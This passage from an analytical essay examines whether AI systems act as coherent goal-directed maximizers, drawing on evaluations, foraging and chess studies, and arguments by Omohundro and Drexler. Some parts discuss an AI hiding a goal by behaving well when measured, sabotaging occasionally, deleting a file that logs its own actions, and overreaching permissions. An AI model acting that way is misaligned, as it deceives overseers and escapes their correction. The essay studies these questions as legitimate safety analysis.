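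The paper's team posted two replies under the critique. One acknowledges that the word "coherence" caused confusion and says that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. It also says that the team did not study whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with one another, and that they had overstated some of the implications for superintelligence. A later version of the paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

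The other reply defends the results, arguing that if a model deceived people in pursuit of a hidden goal, its errors would show up as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. If a model's errors were almost all variance, any unintended goal it pursued would at least differ from one run to the next. The reply also answers the objection that AI companies are working hard to make models reliable over long tasks. It says the companies are reducing the total error without trying to change how much of it is bias.

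The point about deception holds only if the model acts on its hidden goal during the test. If it behaves well whenever someone is measuring it, the measured errors are all ordinary mistakes. Even a model that acts on the goal during testing could escape notice. If it sabotages a program in one run out of ten, in the same way each time, 90% of that error would count as variance under the formula.

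Bias, or consistent error, doesn't show that an AI system has a goal either. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Its errors were consistent, but an agent can follow a simple rule like "run to the right" without representing what doing so will achieve.

The commenter David Johnston offered a more modest defense. He argued that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time, so highly variable failures are some evidence against such a system, though he would call this evidence extremely weak. That seems right, because although the experiments show that a fresh attempt often fixes a failure on a long task, it could fix a mistake in pursuing a goal as easily as a mistake in following a rule. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*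 likewise argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

Another way to look for goals is to measure a model's tendency to use its abilities toward a given goal, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls goal-directedness. Low scores on a task can come from a lack of ability, so the researchers first test the model on the parts of the task separately.

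Suppose a model has to build a tower from blocks and can only measure their heights imprecisely. When asked only for the height of one block, it measures many times and takes the average. But when asked to build the tallest tower, it doesn't use this ability, and instead measures each block once and picks the wrong ones. The evaluation found that most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense, and that prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

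This measure is closer to what the coherence argument is about, because an agent that doesn't fully use its abilities gets worse results than it could. But the experimenter supplies the goal, as in Richens and Everitt's theorems, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model has a goal of its own.

Two other projects measure separately what a single score would combine. *EconEvals* (2025) gives models tasks with conflicting objectives and scores how they trade them off, how coherent their choices are, and how well they perform with only one objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's behavior still suits the goal when its surroundings change, and also examines the model's internal activity. Examining internal activity could help with cases like the agent that ran to the right, if researchers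 can tell whether the model represents the coin at all.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models pick their own goals. In each round of a game, the model chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. It could return to a potion it had already mastered or attempt a new one. A surprise test at the end covered all six.

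In a version with acrobatic moves instead of potions, GPT-5 repeated its previous goal 99% of the time and succeeded in 95% of rounds, but scored 25% on the final test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its goal 60% of the time, succeeded in 59% of rounds and scored 96% on the test. Although both models had the same instructions, GPT-5's behavior fit a goal of immediate success, while Gemini's fit a goal of learning.

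GPT-5.4's behavior is harder to describe as pursuing either goal. When it played the potion game through a website, as people had, it tended to choose the same potion and ingredients again even after they had failed. The recipes never changed, so repeating a failed attempt could not produce a potion. This looks more like a habit, or perhaps difficulty using the website, than like maximization. Both explanations would lead to repetition, so the repetition alone couldn't show whether the model had a goal.

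### Artificial foragers

Patch-leaving tasks have the advantage that researchers can calculate the best behavior. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to collect rewards from two patches. These were not language models but programs that learn from reward by trial and error. After n steps in a patch, an agent received

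r(n) = 30 · e^(−0.01n)

for its next step, so the patch gradually became less rewarding. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 steps apart. By the marginal value theorem, the best stay is about 24 steps when the patches are 3 steps apart and about 40 when they are 9 apart.

One of the agents, DreamerV2, learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to simulate what would happen next. It stayed for close to the optimal time at all four distances, but for at least three of the distances it tended to stay too long, as most animals do in quantitative tests. PPO, an agent that learns without such a model, was far from the optimum. It stayed longest on average in the layout where it should have stayed for the shortest time. A third agent, R2D2, didn't learn the task.

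Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's success to its model of the world. That fits the theorems showing that an agent that does well across many tasks must have learned how its environment works. But the agents also differed in other ways, and the researchers hadn't tuned any of them for this task, so PPO might have done much better with tuning. They also tested the agents on the same four layouts used for training.

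All three agents were trained to maximize the same reward, but only one came close. Training an agent on a reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will maximize that reward. As with animals, staying in a patch somewhat too long reduces these agents' reward only slightly. With patches 3 steps apart, staying 36 steps instead of 24 would lower the reward per step by only about 2%.

Molinaro and colleagues gave language models a related decision in a fishing game. In each of 300 rounds, the player received offers of crab, octopus and fish, and added one of them to a net that could hold only one kind. Filling the net earned a point. Switching to another kind meant losing everything in the net, but could still be worthwhile if the offers had changed enough.

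The researchers calculated how valuable a switch had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to continue. The best possible player would have a value of 0, and a positive value means persisting too long:

| Player | Persistence (best = 0) | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

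Centaur is a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human behavior, yet it was the only player to give up too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted so much that the researchers couldn't calculate a value for it. It switched once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30.

Most of the models therefore erred in the same direction as people and most foraging animals, though persistence alone didn't determine how well they did. Qwen3 and Gemini persisted about equally, but Qwen3 filled fewer nets because it more often switched to the wrong kind of catch. Gemini's similarity to people might come from its training data, since the human results were public.

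Unlike a forager that leaves a patch and keeps what it has eaten, a player who switches in this game loses what is in the net. The models' persistence could therefore reflect reluctance to waste past effort rather than a misjudgment of the habitat's average yield. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) looks for behavior closer to patch leaving in how models list words. Like people, the models name several related words and then move to another group, but this pattern doesn't show that they leave each group at the best time.

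Models do well in some other choice tasks. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), they drew from decks of cards with different wins and losses and found the better decks sooner than people did. But their choices can depend on how the options are presented. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), models spent points to uncover hidden prizes before choosing a basket. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, the study covered 14 models, and misleading suggestions affected them much more than they affected people. The goal was always to get the most points, so a consistent maximizer would have followed a suggestion only when it was likely to help.

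### Chess with and without search

Success at a task doesn't show how a system achieves it. A traditional chess program, for example, searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, then chooses the move that leads to the best result it can secure. Suppose one move seems to give a 70% chance of winning, but the opponent has a reply that cuts this to 20%. Another move gives 55% against any reply. A program that looks ahead will choose the second move.

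In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a network that played strongly without this kind of search. They used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. They trained the network to predict these estimates directly from the board. To play, it chose the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

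The network still chose the move with the highest expected result, but it had learned its estimates from a program that searched. When it was winning easily, many moves had almost the same predicted chance of success, so it could play a series of excellent moves without following a plan to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

Later work made the contrast less sharp. Also in 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, with its search turned off. In a selected set of puzzles, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network seemed to have learned to look ahead to some extent, although nobody had programmed it to. Another Google DeepMind team then trained a language model to play board games and found that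 it played better when it also searched.

An observer could predict any of these systems fairly well by assuming that it wants to win. In most games of ordinary chess, the observer would not see the difference between a search program and Ruoss and colleagues' network. It would matter more if the rules changed so that the aim was to lose all one's pieces. A search program could begin to adapt as soon as someone changed its rules and scoring, though it might need new ways to judge positions. The network would keep choosing moves that used to win until someone retrained it.

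### Persistent goals and misapplied rules

The same uncertainty affects reports of misbehaving AI agents. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions too broadly, as permission for actions nobody had intended.

An AI agent's behavior could come from pursuing a goal persistently or from following a learned rule. Suppose someone asks an agent to clean up a software project, and it deletes a file that records its own actions. It may have worked out that the file would stop it from finishing, or it may have learned the rule "when asked to clean up, delete files that look unnecessary" and applied it to a file that only looked unnecessary. The user would see the same deletion in either case. The agent's explanation may not show which happened, because a model can give a plausible reason that didn't cause the action.

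To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the agent in situations where the explanations predict different actions. In one test, the file could look unnecessary but not block the task. In another, it could look important but block the task. An agent that follows the rule should delete the file only in the first test, while an agent that removes obstacles should delete it only in the second. If the agent removed the obstacle and also found new ways around the block when the usual ones failed, that would be stronger evidence that it was pursuing the assigned task as a goal. It would still not show that the agent had the same goal in its other work.

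## Arguments about what more capable AI systems will become

Tests of today's AI systems can't settle how more capable ones will behave. Some researchers expect such systems to remove their own inconsistencies until they maximize a single utility function. Others expect AI's competence to keep coming from many parts that each do a limited job. Both predictions depend on conditions that also matter for animals and people, such as how much harm an inconsistency does and how hard it is to remove.

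### Self-repair and competition

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential case for global maximization in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and summarized it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He starts from the familiar point that circular preferences waste time and energy. Animals and companies can keep weaknesses like this for a long time because, as Omohundro points out, evolution and markets act only on the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI system that could examine and rewrite its own program could look for every exploitable weakness before any of them caused a loss, and it would have a reason to remove them all if this didn't take too many resources.

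Omohundro also expects such a system to make its goals explicit. Suppose a machine plays both chess and checkers and has to decide how much time to give each. If its priorities are only implicit in complicated code, a later improvement could change them by accident. The machine could make sure its future versions work toward the same ends by writing its priorities down as a utility function and protecting that function. This directly supports the global claim, because one function would cover both games.

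But Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that acts to accomplish some goal, so he assumes what Shah said the theorems don't provide. The condition about resources also matters a great deal, because checking a set of beliefs for consistency quickly becomes impossible, as the philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out. Just 140 logically independent beliefs have about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them.

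Preference cycles are easier to avoid, because a system can score each option instead of comparing every pair. But consistent scores can still be bad, as they were when the portfolio optimizers used poor estimates.

Competition could also push AI systems toward consistency. Economists have long argued that markets move money away from people who make bad decisions. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe several limits to this argument. Finding and exploiting a mistake takes time and money, and a trader who bets against a mistaken price can go broke before the price corrects. Rational traders may even buy an overpriced asset themselves, planning to sell before the price falls.

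In some games, a few careless players change what everyone else should do. Suppose each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all pick 0. If a fifth of the players pick 50 on average and the rest know this, the best number x for the rest satisfies

x = 2/3 × (0.2 × 50 + 0.8x),

so they should pick about 14. In other games, careful players cancel out the mistakes. If too many careless firms enter a market, for example, careful ones stay out.

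A market can also look rational when its members aren't. When the price of a good rises, even shoppers who choose at random tend to buy less of it, because they can afford less of it. So orderly markets among AI agents would not show that each agent had a single utility function.

### Training on results

A newer argument for maximization is based on how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning on verifiable results, a model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems or programs that must pass tests. Training makes the model more likely to act as it did in its successful attempts. A model that keeps repeating steps without making progress runs out of time and fails more often, so training weakens whatever causes this. This could supply the premise that Shah found missing, because it gives the model a tendency to bring about particular outcomes.

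The training method limits how far this argument goes. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the scores. Suppose three out of ten attempts at a programming task succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.3, so each success is 0.7 above average and each failure is 0.3 below. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

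These comparisons don't involve any other task, so they don't determine how much success in math to give up for more success in programming. A model could become excellent at both and still have no consistent way to trade one against the other. Training also rewards whatever works, even a simple rule like the video game agent's "run to the right".

### Collections of services

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI need not take the form of a single agent. He describes a world in which AI systems provide services, each with a limited task. A translation service, for example, might draw on more knowledge than any human has, but its task ends when it delivers the translation.

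Such a service can easily satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, since a system that acts only once can't contradict itself. Drexler adds that rational services don't have to maximize anything as a group. One service could propose a plan and another could look for faults in it, and the client would benefit from their disagreement. The client could also ask one service about another's work, which wouldn't be possible if they were a single agent.

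Drexler also argues that stronger optimization can make AI systems narrower, because abilities that a system doesn't need for its task use up resources. He wrote that an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers.

That part of Drexler's argument has not held up well. Developers now train foundation models on broad data and use the same model for translation, planning and many other tasks. Many skills turned out to be more efficient to learn together than separately. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes his report for neglecting foundation models, which have changed how we should think about specialization.

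Drexler's distinction between abilities and goals still holds despite this criticism. He thought developers might need broad, humanlike learning to build general intelligence, but argued that they could still use the resulting skills for limited tasks. A model that can translate and plan routes needn't have a goal that covers both. Drexler also accepted that people could combine services into a single powerful agent, and that dangerous agents might emerge from services by accident. An AI agent that works for weeks, keeps notes and assigns tasks to other AI systems resembles his services much less than a translator does.

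### When thinking costs more than it gains

A machine with limited time can't always search for the best action. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program could calculate how long to think about each move, but that also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge whole programs instead of single actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its machine can run.

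*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple case where thinking longer doesn't increase earnings. You have 100 seconds to answer as many questions as you can, each with two possible answers. Answering takes 1 second, a right answer earns $1, and a wrong one costs nothing. If you guess every time, you earn $50 on average. If you instead take an extra second on each question to imagine one way things might turn out, and pick the answer that would be right in that case, you only have time for 50 questions. You couldn't earn more than $50 even if you got them all right.

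You would usually earn much less. Suppose the better answer to each question is right 80% of the time, and you imagine outcomes as often as they really occur. You will then be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If you imagine three outcomes and go with the majority, you will be right about 74% of the time. Your average earnings depend on how long it takes to imagine each outcome:

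| Time per outcome | Guess | Imagine one | Imagine three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $50 | $34 | $18 |
| 0.1 seconds | $50 | $62 | $57 |
| 0.01 seconds | $50 | $67 | $72 |

The best policy in each row sometimes gives different answers to the same question, yet it earns more than the other two. Which policy is best also depends on the stakes. If each wrong answer cost $1, guessing would earn nothing on average, and imagining one outcome would be worthwhile even if it took a full second.

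Leonard Savage noticed a similar problem with his own theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate that digit to follow the theory fully, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea of bounded optimality to human thinking. They score a way of deciding by

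average value of the result − average cost of the time and mental effort.

They argue that a simple heuristic will almost always score higher than trying to optimize, because optimizing takes so much effort. People usually don't have to work out which heuristic is best, since they already have good ones from evolution, childhood development and learning. This helps avoid an infinite regress that Bhui and colleagues describe, in which an agent must think about how much to think, then about how much to think about that, and so on. Some part of the agent has to be fixed in advance to stop the regress.

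On this view, if anything is maximized, evolution or training does most of the maximizing, and the resulting program may never calculate an expected utility. But the argument gets weaker as computation gets cheaper (see the last row of the table).

### Between one goal and many rules

AI systems could also end up consistent within each kind of task but not across them, like the hospital whose two departments put different prices on a life. Omohundro says irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. He and Drexler disagree about whether the parts of an advanced AI system would resolve such conflicts.

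John Wentworth has described systems like this as committees of subagents with incomplete joint preferences. Suppose an AI system manages two software projects, and it has one component that promotes speed and another that promotes security. Each can veto these changes:

| Change | Value to speed component | Value to security component |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a slow check from project 1 | +5 | −1 |
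| Add a check to project 2 | −1 | +5 |

The components will reject both changes if they consider one project at a time, but they will accept them as a package because each component then gains 4. Wentworth and Lorell's pizza argument suggests that components will look for deals like this until they act as a single maximizer.

The components can make the deal only if they know about both projects and can rely on each other. Drexler suggests that this might not happen, because a component that always applies the same fixed function can't negotiate. Developers may also prefer components that can't negotiate, because a security component that trades away checks could be dangerous. The system would then pass up some gains but do what its designers wanted.

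### How often inconsistency has a cost

Natural selection does little about errors that barely affect an animal's survival or reproduction. Training on results has the same weakness, but it can detect quite small losses in performance. Suppose a habit lowers a model's success rate from 60% to 59%. Clearly distinguishing that difference from luck would take about 19,000 attempts with the habit and 19,000 without it. That is feasible for a developer with a lot of computing power, at least for short tasks.

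The quality of the feedback also matters. Bhui and colleagues contrast "kind" environments, where feedback is prompt and complete, with "wicked" ones, where it is late, incomplete or misleading. Math and programming tasks with automatic checks are fairly kind. Running a business is more wicked, because the results take months and depend partly on luck. So we should expect training to remove inconsistencies from an AI system's programming sooner than from its business strategy.

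Unlike starlings, AI agents might meet traders who know their preferences. Someone who wanted to exploit a shopping agent could privately test a copy thousands of times, then use whatever worked against every other copy. This would expose circular preferences to much more exploitation than animals or people normally face. Arkes and colleagues found no record of a person repeatedly losing money because of such preferences. Developers already train agents to resist some attacks, such as instructions hidden in web pages, but these attacks don't depend on inconsistent preferences. Ordinary training tasks rarely include a trader who tries to exploit circular preferences.

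### Whether training has one currency

Evolution selects for something close to a single measure, reproductive success, yet it has produced animals with separate drives for food, safety and sex. Training an AI system on a single measure of success therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will have a single goal. Bhui and colleagues note that a process can diverge from the objective that shaped it when it follows an imperfect proxy. A taste for sugar, for example, helped our ancestors find energy but can now make people ill.

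Developers typically train an AI model first to predict text, then to give answers that people or other models rate highly, and also to pass automatic checks. The reward is always a number, but these scores measure different things, and training does not have to put them on a common scale. For example, it does not have to establish how many passed software tests are worth one polite reply.

Developers set an exchange rate when they combine several scores within one task. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.05 points for every 1,000 words of reasoning. Another 1,000 words raises the expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. A model that learned this trade-off perfectly would apply it consistently within the task. But the developer could use a different penalty for another task, and the model would then learn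 a different trade-off there.

### How varied the tasks are

An animal can rely on simple rules if its surroundings stay much the same, but developers train AI models on an enormous range of tasks, so the comparison between the two is weakest here. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a separate heuristic for every situation would require far too many resources, partly because the agent would have to choose between them. Richens and Everitt's theorems also imply that an agent that does well across enough goals or changes in its environment must have learned a good deal about how that environment works. We should therefore expect capable models to share knowledge and planning methods between tasks.

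They could share all of this without sharing a goal. If developers trained a model separately to run a hospital's cardiology and oncology departments, nothing would make it willing to spend the same amount to save a life in both. Training it to run the whole hospital, and scoring it on total lives saved, would push the two amounts closer together.

How broadly an AI system acts like an expected-utility maximizer depends a lot on what developers count as one task. Many training tasks are short and separate, such as solving one problem or fixing one bug in a program. As developers train agents on longer projects, more decisions will affect the same final score, and training will put more pressure on the agents to make those decisions consistently. Agents could therefore act like maximizers across more of their decisions without ever doing so across all of them.

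### What computation costs

Thinking takes energy and time, and a bird that hesitates may lose its meal. For AI systems, thinking uses computing power, which costs money, and makes users wait. Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, which makes sense if a better answer is worth the extra computing and delay. As in the guessing game, when thinking takes fewer resources, the best policy should rely less on quick rules and more on calculation. But more calculation doesn't always make behavior more consistent. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, models' errors varied more from one attempt to the next after longer reasoning.

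A developer can also correct a model once and give the new version to everyone, whereas a starling that learns a better habit can't copy it directly into other starlings. A flaw that costs users one cent per task would cost them $10 million over a billion tasks. It could therefore be worth spending a lot to remove a flaw that natural selection would barely affect. But developers would have to know about the flaw, and they might profit more from spending the money on new abilities.

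### Noticing and correcting inconsistency

We have little reason to think a starling can look back over its choices and notice a cycle. People can, and many of the participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment revised their choices when they saw which axioms they had broken. A language model can also read a record of its own choices and point out a contradiction. But what it learned in training usually stays fixed while it works, so the correction lasts only as long as it remains in the conversation or the model's notes. A lasting change usually requires more training, which developers control.

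AI Impacts notes that an AI system's creators might correct it even if it couldn't correct itself. But they would mainly want its preferences to match their own, and any gain in consistency could be a side effect. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent ranking, but which option comes first depends on which preference is reversed. A developer would presumably choose the ranking that suited its customers, while a system that corrected itself might choose another.

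Omohundro's argument would apply more directly to an AI system that helped train its successor. Such a system could search thousands of records for contradictions and propose lasting changes. It might then be able to influence which preference to reverse, unless people checked its proposals closely enough to make that choice themselves.
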